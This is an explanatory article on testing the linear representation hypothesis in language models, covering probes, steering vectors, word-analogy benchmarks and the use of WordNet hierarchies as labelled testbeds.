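# How taxonomies and relation networks are used to test whether language models represent concepts linearly

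## What it means for a concept to be linearly represented

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a language model encodes a concept, such as "animal", "past tense" or "French", as a direction in the vector spaces it uses for computation. Much research on the internal workings of neural networks relies on this hypothesis. If it holds, researchers can tell whether a model is representing animals by measuring how far a vector points in the "animal" direction, and they can change the concept being represented by adding another vector. The idea goes back at least to 2013 and word-vector analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", but the name became common only recently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

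Testing whether a language model represents concepts linearly requires concepts with labels fixed in advance. For "animal", the labels should specify which words fall under it, which do not, and preferably how it relates to "mammal" and "dog". A testbed is a set of labelled concepts and relations, with rules for turning it into a test of a model. Testbeds can be built from sources such as taxonomies, which are curated hierarchies of kinds, and relation networks, which connect concepts by many types of link. Whether either source is suitable depends on exactly what the test is supposed to show, which takes some formal definitions to state.

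### From text to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to these vectors. An attention block adds information from earlier positions in the text, then a feed-forward block computes something from the result and adds that too. The running total at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states.

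To pick the next token, the model compares the last hidden state with a second set of vectors, the unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final hidden state that a text x produces and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

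P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": divide by the sum over the whole vocabulary and the probabilities add up to one.

Take an invented model with two dimensions and four words, and a text whose final hidden state is (1, 0.5).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability | Probability after adding (0, −1) to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
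| queen | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| man | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| woman | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Park and colleagues separate three things that people mean by "linear", and the toy model has all of them. Subtract "king" from "queen" and the result is (0, 2); subtract "man" from "woman" and it is (0, 2) again, so one direction serves for male-to-female whatever the pair. Next, take the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king". The normalising sum cancels, which leaves

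log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = (1, 0.5) · (0, 2) = 1

so a linear function of the hidden state gives the model's lean towards the female word. A probe, a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's vectors, looks for functions of this kind. The last column of the table shows the third sense, steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the output. "King" and "queen" trade places, while the two royal words together keep their 0.73. The gender changed and the rank did not.

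The algebra relies on the unembedding vectors, so it applies only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues object to papers that use it to justify claims about earlier layers. They also note that experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers rather than the last one. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch.

The output probabilities also don't determine the angles between concept directions. If we replace each unembedding vector (a, b) in the toy model with (a + b, b), and the hidden state (1, 0.5) with (1, −0.5), every score stays the same. But the royal and gender directions, which were at right angles, are now 45 degrees apart. A test that predicts right angles therefore depends on a choice of coordinates, which the tester has to defend. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis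 is a family of claims, each tied to the changes of coordinates under which it is supposed to hold. They add that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even when both are stored as 4,096 numbers, because a change of coordinates transforms them differently.

### All features, or some

The hypothesis is usually stated as "neural networks represent features of the input as directions", a wording that comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. "Feature" here covers anything about an input that a network might keep track of, including concepts. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two readings of this claim in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak reading is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong reading is that all or the vast majority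 are. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak reading is good and the strong reading is probably false.

As Lee and colleagues restate it, the strong form covers "all features", so a single counterexample would refute it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, offers one in the circles on which some models place the days of the week. Smith's own wording, "vast majority", is harder to refute, because that would require counting features and nobody knows how to do so. Whether the circles are a counterexample is also arguable. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he judged the second to be the important one. A two-dimensional feature might satisfy that second claim.

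A single success confirms the weak form, but a failure can't refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". A success also doesn't generalize far. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one group studied by turning "king" into "queen" and another through sentences about asking a nurse a question. The two may have little in common beyond the name. Models also keep changing, so a result about last year's vectors may not hold for this year's.

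### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to drop the general question and ask about one feature at a time. Fix a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution D of inputs. Write h(x) for the hidden state at that layer, y(x) for the correct label of input x, ℓ for a penalty on wrong answers and ε for the error one is prepared to tolerate. The model linearly represents the feature, there and on those inputs, if some matrix W and offset b exist for which

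E<sub>x∼D</sub> [ ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

The left side is the average penalty of a linear readout. If the penalty is one for a mistake and zero otherwise, the average is one minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires 95% accuracy.

Suppose someone claims that Llama 3.1 8B linearly represents "animal" at layer 16, over English nouns, with an error tolerance of 0.05. The claim is false if no linear rule at that layer correctly classifies at least 95% of the nouns as animals or non-animals. If they then propose layer 20 instead, they are making a new claim.

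The label y(x) has to come from outside the model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function of the text alone that would exist even if there were no language models. For concepts like "animal", a taxonomy can supply that function.

The definition requires only that some W and b exist, which is a weak condition in 4,096 dimensions. If 1,000 nouns are labelled by coin toss, a linear rule can still sort them perfectly unless their vectors are unusually aligned. Accuracy on a probe's training words is therefore almost no evidence that the concept is linearly represented, and D has to extend well beyond those words. New sentences may not be enough if they contain the same words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard worry, that a probe can score highly by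 memorising which word is which, and the standard remedy, a control task that gives each word a random label. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its score on the real ones is little evidence about the concept.

Even a probe score measured on new inputs can mislead. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation in which two known variables fed a small network. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly even when the network's weights were random and untrained and it was only about 100 units wide. When the regression was reversed to predict the network's features from the variables, the results differed sharply. In wide networks, the variables explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's features, compared with 99% in a network trained to report the variables under a penalty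 on large weights. The probe score alone could not distinguish these cases. The paper's tests on real models used vision systems, so it is less clear how badly this affects language models, but it is a good reason to compare any probe score with an untrained network's score.

### Formed and used

A probe gives evidence about whether a representation has formed, meaning that the model has processed the text into a hidden state from which a linear rule can recover the concept. It does not show whether the rest of the model then uses that representation to produce its output. In the second half of their definition, Lee and colleagues say that the model uses the representation if a specified change to the hidden state produces the matching change in the output.

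A clear positive case comes from Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*. Srivastav collected hidden states for matching English and Chinese sentences, picked out the axis that best separated the two languages, and pushed hidden states along it while the model wrote:

h′ = h + α Δ d

Here d is the unit vector along the axis, Δ is the average gap between the languages along it, and α sets the strength of the push. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, with α = 5, the share of Chinese characters in text that would otherwise have been English rose to 99.4%. With a push of the same size in a random direction, the share was 2.7%. This comparison is needed because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model somehow, and the experiment has to show that this direction has an effect that others don't.

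A concept can be readable from a model's hidden states even if editing those states does not reliably change the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) read the parent category of organisms from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B with an accuracy of 0.80. When they pushed the hidden states from one parent category towards another, the model's output came to favour the new parent in only 12% of cases.

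When an intervention fails, the model may still use the category, because the method may have found a direction that correlates with the concept but isn't the one later layers act on. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives evidence that this happens. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and it improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama models and 118% in Gemma models. This suggests that part of what an ordinary probe picks up predicts the concept but has little or no effect on later computation. A failed intervention is therefore stronger evidence against the particular vector than against the model's use of the concept. A successful intervention, compared with a random control, is decent evidence that the model uses the concept.

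### Why the test data belong to the claim

Whether a concept counts as linearly represented can depend on how the feature is defined and on the distribution of inputs. The best-known example of the first involves OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and accuracy reached 99% by the fourth layer of the same model. Colour can be worked out from "mine or yours" and whose turn it is, but the relation between them reverses every move, and a linear rule cannot make that reversal. A researcher who used only the colour labels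 would have reported a counterexample to the hypothesis.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of labels. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained to tell true from false on plain factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. That is roughly what one would expect if those layers represented something like whether words belong together, which matches truth until a statement is negated. From the middle layers on, the probes handled negation. If the test set had contained no negations, the results would have seemed to show a truth direction at layer 4.

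Training a probe on more varied data can partly fix its failure to generalize. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, where 0.5 is chance. But a probe trained on one particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

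The same problem arises with "animal". A probe that separates dogs and herons from hammers and trucks may be detecting "living thing", or "noun that goes with verbs like eat". Revealing this would require a test set that includes plants, body parts or fictional beasts. A hierarchy helps because it supplies near misses as well as members, in this case everything that falls under "living thing" but not under "animal". It also suits concepts such as "animal" that have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". The lack of an opposite led Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, to move from word pairs to WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English word senses.

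### The parts of a test

A full test starts with a taxonomy or relation network, which fixes the labels and relations before anyone looks at the model. An estimator then turns the labelled words into a concept vector by averaging, training a probe or using a more elaborate method. The test also needs a falsifiable prediction. For hierarchies, the main one is that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". As a control, researchers repeat the analysis with shuffled labels or random vectors to see whether the prediction holds even when the vectors don't reflect the concepts' meanings. They also intervene on the model by adding the concept vector to a hidden state and checking whether the output changes as expected.

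## Word-pair lists as the first test data

The first test data were lists of word pairs, such as man and woman, car and cars, or France and Paris, which are much simpler than a taxonomy. Each list stands for one relation, and the prediction is that the difference between the two words' vectors is the same for every pair. Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig built a test on this idea in 2013, using word embeddings, an older technique that learns one fixed vector for each word from a large body of text.

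### The analogy test

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a researcher takes four steps:

1. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". The difference is the offset.
2. Add the offset to the vector for "king", which gives king − man + woman.
3. Compare this landing point with every word in the vocabulary by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
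4. Strike out "man", "woman" and "king", and answer with the most similar word that remains.

The answer is correct if it is "queen". Most of the score depends on the last step, though it looks minor. In an example with four invented vectors, the landing point is (4, 1.5).

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to the landing point |
|---|---|---|
| king | (4, 1) | 0.99 |
| queen | (3, 2) | 0.97 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.91 |
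| woman | (1, 1.5) | 0.81 |

The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0.5), and the offset from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 1). These offsets are 45 degrees apart, so the pairs don't share a direction. Adding the first offset to "king" gives a point that is still closest to "king", because the offset is so short. Once the test excludes "king", the answer becomes "queen" and the question counts as a success.

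Real word vectors usually behave like this. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, kept the input words as possible answers and found that the nearest word was the starting word ("king" here) for 93% of questions and the second word of the example pair ("woman") for another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, made the same change with a popular set of vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Typical answers took the form "man is to king as woman is to king". Linzen grants that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the input words, so excluding them is reasonable, but a correct answer is then weak evidence that the offsets agree.

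Linzen also tried leaving out the offset. For plurals, answering with the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Across all the relations, the offset raised average accuracy from 24% with the nearest neighbour alone to 60%. So the vectors have some consistent directions, though far fewer than you would infer from the headline scores.

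Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, explain why similarity matters so much. When all vectors have length one, the search for the word closest to king − man + woman picks the same word x as a search for the largest value of

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

The analogy test selects a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" and unlike "man", so it can select "queen" even if the word pairs share no offset. When Levy and Goldberg scored candidates only on whether the step from "king" pointed the same way as the step from "man" to "woman", accuracy on the standard question set dropped from 62.7% to 14.5%. Many feminine words lie in roughly that direction from "king" without being royal. In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) argued against using analogies as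 a benchmark at all.

### BATS and the trouble with hypernyms

The standard question set, the Google analogy test, was also unbalanced. Two of its 14 relations paired countries with their capitals, and those two made up 57% of the semantic questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced replacement, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). BATS has 40 relations, ten in each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation. Combining the pairs gives 99,200 questions.

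GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, had scored about 75% on the Google test but scored 28.5% on BATS. The mix of relations can explain the drop, but a poor copy of GloVe can't, because the version that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 80.4% on the Google test. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) broke down the scores by relation type in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*. They also tried replacing the offset of one example pair with the average offset of 48 pairs.

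| Type of relation | Examples | GloVe, offset from one pair | GloVe, average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student–students, strong–stronger | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| World knowledge | Athens–Greece, blood–red | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Lexical relations | cat–feline, car–engine, up–down | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Word formation | life–lifeless, able–unable | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The lexical relations include hypernymy, the relation from which a taxonomy is built, and accuracy on it was low. Gladkova and colleagues report scores for each relation with another set of vectors, which they made by compressing counts of which words occur near each other. Depending on how wide a stretch of text they counted over, accuracy was 69–79% for capitals, 24–33% for opposites such as up and down, 6–11% for the hypernyms of animals, 4–5% for other hypernyms, and 3–4% for parts and wholes. The scores were this low even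 though marking was lenient, with both "mammal" and "canine" counted as correct for "dog".

Gladkova and colleagues found it unclear why lexical relations were so hard. For hypernyms, part of the reason is that a constant offset can't lead from several words to the same word unless those words have the same vector. If the step from "turtle" to "reptile" were the same as the step from "snake" to "reptile", then "turtle" and "snake" would have the same vector. Linzen suspected a similar problem with American cities and their states, where accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when the questions were reversed.

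The exclusion rule, which inflates scores for one-to-one relations, can also make a hypernym question impossible to answer correctly. Nissim and colleagues note that the right answer to "cat is to animal as dog is to what?" is "animal", which the rule excludes because it is one of the input words. BATS avoids some of this problem by accepting several answers, but probably not all of it. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that word vectors lack information about kinds, and better evidence that a constant offset is the wrong prediction for a hierarchy.

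### Concepts as counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, kept the word pairs but moved the test to a modern language model and replaced the search for a nearest word with a definition. A concept, for them, is anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. The concept male⇒female consists of pairs such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), whose members differ in gender and nothing else. They call these counterfactual pairs. The model has a direction v<sub>W</sub> for a concept W if every pair (y₀, y₁) satisfies

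γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = α v<sub>W</sub>, with α > 0

where γ is the unembedding vector. The number α may differ from pair to pair, so the steps must point the same way but needn't be equally long. There is no search through the vocabulary, and so no input word to exclude.

This definition covers the shared direction, one of the three meanings of "linear". It also implies that a concept can be read off the hidden state. As in the toy model with four words, the log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals α λ(x) · v<sub>W</sub>. The direction from the word pairs therefore works as a probe without any training, and it has an advantage over a trained probe. If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also learn to rely on maleness, but a direction taken from pairs like "king" and "roi" would not.

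Steering takes more work. The vector to add to the hidden state, s<sub>W</sub>, has to raise the odds of the target concept and leave other concepts alone. But it can't leave all of them alone. A change from English to French also affects whether the text is Russian. Park and colleagues therefore restrict the requirement to causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary freely of each other. Language and gender qualify, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The conditions on the steering vector are then

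s<sub>W</sub> · v<sub>W</sub> > 0 and s<sub>W</sub> · v<sub>Z</sub> = 0 for every Z causally separable from W

Each concept now has one vector for reading and another for steering, and the question is how to compute the steering vector from the reading vector.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues' answer is to change how angles are measured. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and two vectors are orthogonal when that number is zero. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but any rule of the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv is also an inner product if M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive product with itself. A causal inner product is one for which ⟨v<sub>W</sub>, v<sub>Z</sub>⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. Given such an M, the steering vector is M v<sub>W</sub>. Its dot product with v<sub>W</sub> is positive,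 and its dot product with v<sub>Z</sub> is zero for every Z causally separable from W, as the two conditions require. One list of word pairs therefore yields a shared direction, a probe and a steering vector.

Finding M by checking every pair of separable concepts would take far too many concepts, so Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn word is French barely helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows M down but leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues acknowledge having no principle for choosing those numbers, and they use the simplest option, M = Cov(γ)<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors.

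Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products:

g(y) = Cov(γ)<sup>−1/2</sup> (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. Subtracting it centres the vectors on zero, and the matrix then rescales them so that they have equal variance in every direction. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the difference between two words' vectors, because it cancels, but it does change the vectors of single words.

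The toy model of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" shows what this buys. Replacing each unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) left the model's behaviour unchanged but turned the right angle between the royal direction and the gender direction into 45 degrees. In the new coordinates these directions are (1, 0) and (2, 2), and the inverse covariance matrix of the four words has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 5). The causal inner product is

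(1, 0) M (2, 2)ᵀ = (4, −4) · (2, 2) = 0

so the right angle is back. This works for any invertible change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. The estimate thus removes one arbitrary choice from a test of angles. Whether the resulting right angles mean much is another matter, since *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that whitening makes most vectors nearly orthogonal whatever they stand for.

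### Which pairs passed

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B, using word pairs from BATS and other sources, including some that ChatGPT generated. Each word had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs in its list and measured how far that pair's own difference pointed along the average. They then did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. A concept passed if its own pairs lined up clearly better than the random ones.

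| Concepts | Example | Pairs per concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on verb forms and words made from verbs | accept → accepts | 6–47 | passed |
| Four on adjective forms | bad → worse | 5–19 | passed |
| Four on translation | April → avril | 22–46 | passed |
| Plural, capital letter, word frequency, size, colour, capital city, possessive, gender | actor → actress | 4–63 | passed |
| Thing and part | bus → seats | 13 | failed |

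Twenty-six of the 27 concepts passed, but the test was easy to pass. The average difference over a list is the average of the second words minus the average of the first words, so it is the same however the first and second words are paired. The list for colour, with pairs like "ant" and "black", might pass merely because colour words as a group lie in a different region from the names of things. The average difference would then be a direction for "colour word", and the model needn't link ants with black at all. The list for parts may also have failed for this reason, since seats and engines have too little in common to share a region, but its 13 pairs are too few to settle the matter. None of the 27 concepts was a hypernym relation, although BATS has lists for them.

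The angles were mostly as predicted. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to be between related concepts, such as two verb forms or two translation pairs. The ordinary dot product did nearly as well on LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues, though it wrongly showed word frequency as related to many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the dot product failed to capture the semantic pattern, while the causal inner product still captured it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same method to the directions for different languages.

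The directions also worked on text. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated hidden states for French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male⇒female direction did not. To test steering, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT generate openings that the model would complete with "king", such as "Long live the", and added growing multiples of the male⇒female steering vector to the hidden state. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. At moderate multiples, "queen" became the most likely next word. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", however, the largest multiple made "woman" the most likely next word, which changed the gender as intended but lost the royal meaning.

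### Concepts that have no pairs

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists several difficulties with counterfactual pairs. They work only for concepts with two values, each expressed by a single token. One pair can fit more than one concept, so a list of pairs may not isolate the intended one. Some concepts, such as truthfulness, don't correspond to any particular pair of words.

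"Animal" has the same problem. Pairing it with an opposite would require a word that means the same as "dog" except that it isn't an animal. "Truck" doesn't work because it also differs from "dog" in being manufactured, having wheels and much else, and "oak" has a different set of extra differences. Park and colleagues turned to WordNet in their 2025 paper because of this missing opposite.

Pairing every animal with the word "animal" doesn't help either. The direction from "dog", "cat" and "heron" to "animal" would have to be the same, which would place every animal on a single line running out from "animal". Their vectors could then differ only in distance along that line, which is too little to capture all the other ways a heron differs from a dog. In a 2024 talk, Park and colleagues described the challenge that a linear direction can encode only a binary concept, next to a diagram with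 dogs, tigers and elephants under "mammal", and mammals, birds and fish under "animal". Testing concepts like these requires data that list the members of each category and show which categories contain others.

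## What makes a hierarchy a good testbed

WordNet, a database of English words that George Miller's group at Princeton University began building by hand in the 1980s, provides this information for thousands of categories. It is free and very large, so researchers use it for many purposes it wasn't designed for. *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2001) describes it as a flawed ontology, or formal account of what kinds of things there are and how they relate, but better than the alternatives. To test a language model with WordNet, researchers have to turn it into lists of tokens, and how they do this affects what the test can show.

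### Synsets and links

WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. The word "dog" belongs to seven noun synsets, including those for the animal, a frankfurter and a metal support for logs in a fireplace. In the usual naming scheme, mammal.n.01 is the first noun sense of "mammal". Each synset links to its hypernyms, the broader synsets directly above it. The compilers added a link if English speakers would accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y".

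Miller (1990), in *Nouns in WordNet*, took this arrangement from dictionaries, which typically define a common noun by giving a broader term and then the features that set the noun apart. Hierarchical orthogonality, the right-angle prediction, has much the same form, in which "mammal" is "animal" plus an orthogonal part.

The manual page openSUSE's *wnstats* gives the size of WordNet 3.0:

| | Nouns | Verbs |
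|---|---|---|
| Distinct words and phrases | 117,798 | 11,529 |
| Synsets | 82,115 | 13,767 |
| Words with more than one sense | 15,935 (14%) | 5,252 (46%) |
| Average senses per word | 1.24 | 2.17 |

The 14% figure understates the ambiguity in a test of nouns. Most nouns in WordNet are rare, while the words a model stores as single tokens are mostly common, and common words tend to have more senses.

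The longest path from "dog" to the top of WordNet's noun hierarchy has 13 links. It runs through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing, whole, object and physical entity to "entity", which has been the single root since version 2.1. But "dog" has a second parent, "domestic animal", which sits directly under "animal" and shortens the path to 8 links. WordNet is therefore a graph rather than a tree. The verbs have many separate roots and shallower hierarchies, and their links have a slightly different meaning because they connect an action to a particular way of doing it, such as walking to strolling.

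Early versions of WordNet used the same link for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman", although the first relates two classes and the second puts one person into a class. In *WordNet Nouns*, Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 candidate synsets by hand and tagged 7,671 as instances, mostly people and places. They disagreed about the Bible, which Miller considered a class because WordNet lists several versions of it, such as the Vulgate, as hyponyms. In a test of categories, an instance such as Berlin can serve as a member of the category "city", but not as a subcategory with its own vector, because nothing falls under it.

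### What the test requires

Park and colleagues write Y(w) for the set of tokens that have an attribute w, so Y(mammal) contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". They define one attribute z as subordinate to another, w, when

Y(z) ⊆ Y(w)

which means that every word for z is also a word for w. Their prediction of right angles depends on this inclusion. Adding the "animal" vector to a hidden state should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, and for that to be so, the "animal" vector has to be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". If some of the words for mammals weren't words for animals, the argument would fail at the start.

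Inclusion also has to hold across every level of the hierarchy, because the word set for a concept includes the words for everything below it. Kaplan and Schubert found a chain in WordNet where this fails. Gold dust is a kind of gold, gold is a noble metal, and a noble metal is a metallic element. Each link seems right on its own, but gold dust is not an element. The word "gold" refers to the material in the first link and to the chemical element in the second.

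The hierarchy needs several levels, because a single parent and child give only one angle to measure. With "animal", "mammal" and "carnivore", a researcher can also check whether the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the step from "mammal" to "carnivore". Without the third level, the test can't show whether the pattern continues down the hierarchy or holds only for one broad category and its immediate subcategories.

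Siblings (concepts that share a parent) should have few words in common. If two siblings share most of their words, the difference between their vectors depends on the few they don't share, so it is short and mostly noise. Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The noisy difference would therefore look orthogonal to the parent and pass the test.

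Each concept also needs enough words, because its vector is estimated from them. Gemma-2B, the main model Park and colleagues tested, has vectors of 2,048 numbers. If a concept has 50 words and the researcher sets aside 30% of them for testing, 35 remain to estimate one direction in that space. With far fewer, the direction would mostly reflect quirks of the particular words chosen.

The labels have to come from somewhere other than a language model. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses attributes such as "can fly" and "has fur", which WordNet doesn't have. GPT-4o proposed the attributes for five parts of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition) and labelled which objects had them, and the paper treats those labels as the correct answers. If GPT-4o and the tested model had learned the same mistake from similar training text, the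 test would count that mistake as a success.

Park and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. They found WordNet subcategories of "animal" such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate" unintuitive, so for their diagrams they had ChatGPT-4 generate lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, which they checked by hand. Their diagrams of the animal hierarchy therefore use labels generated by a model, while their measurements over hundreds of concepts use WordNet's. WordNet's links are safer because people wrote them, but they aren't fully independent of the models either, because WordNet has been on the internet for decades and is probably in most models' training data.

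A concept should have several large branches, so that a researcher can leave out a whole branch when estimating its vector. Park and colleagues split each word set word by word, using 70% for estimation and 30% for testing. Since their sets include plurals, "dog" can end up in the estimation part and "dogs" in the test part, which makes "dogs" hardly a new word. A harder test would estimate the vector for "mammal" without any rodents and check whether "mouse" and "squirrel" still score as mammals. If they did, the vector would have to reflect something that rodents share with other mammals.

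### Building the word set for "mammal"

Ambiguity causes trouble at a particular point in the construction of a word set. Following the procedure of Park and colleagues, a researcher would build the set for "mammal" as follows:

1. Start from the synset mammal.n.01.
2. Follow the links downwards and collect every synset below it. One branch leads through carnivores and canines to dogs, another through rodents to mice.
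3. List the words in those synsets. The synset for dogs contributes "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris".
4. Add plurals and capitalised forms, which turns "dog" into "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs".
5. Keep the forms that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, in the version that begins with a space, because the model uses that version at the start of a word. "Domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris" drop out, and so does any rare animal whose name the model splits into pieces.

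Step 3 discards word senses by replacing synsets, each of which has one meaning, with strings of letters. The same string can therefore enter several sets through different synsets, but the model has only one unembedding vector for each token, whatever its meaning.

| Word | Sense that puts it under "mammal" | Another sense | Other set it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | domestic animal | frankfurter | food |
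| mouse | small rodent | hand-operated computer device | device |
| boxer | breed of dog | someone who fights with their fists | person |
| man | member of the human family | adult male | person |

The word "dog" is a member of the set for "food", just as "bread" is. The theory of Park and colleagues predicts that all members of a set have the same dot product with the concept's vector, so a model would fit the prediction better if it represented dogs and bread as equally edible. A model that represents dogs sensibly would score worse because of the labels. "Boxer" is a poor example of a mammal because its vector probably has more to do with fighting than with dogs.

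The last row of the table shows a stranger error: the mammal set includes "man" but not "woman". WordNet has a zoological synset for humans that includes "man". All senses of "woman" fall under other synsets, and WordNet places "person" under "organism" without going through "mammal".

Many of the stray words follow a pattern, which makes them more harmful than a few random ones would be. English speakers call people pigs, rats, foxes and wolves, and WordNet has a separate synset for each insult, so the set for "person" contains a good number of animal names. The sets for "bird" and "food" likewise share "chicken", "duck" and "turkey". Shared words pull the vectors of two concepts together, so "person" and "mammal" may look more similar in the model than they are, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a discovery about how the model represents people.

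### Two ways to filter

Park and colleagues collected all noun and verb synsets and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets, which is less than 1% of the noun synsets and about 3% of the verb synsets by the count for WordNet 3.0. They list no step for removing ambiguous words, so "dog" stays in every set it falls under.

A concept can also reach fifty words with only a few distinct nouns or verbs, because plurals and capitalised forms count separately. A noun with all four forms in the vocabulary counts four times, so 13 nouns could be enough. A regular verb has four forms ("walk", "walks", "walked", "walking"), each of which can be capitalised, so seven verbs could be enough. In a set that small, one ambiguous word with all its forms makes up 8% of a noun concept or 14% of a verb concept. This makes the verb results more doubtful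 than the noun results, since nearly half of the verbs in WordNet are ambiguous.

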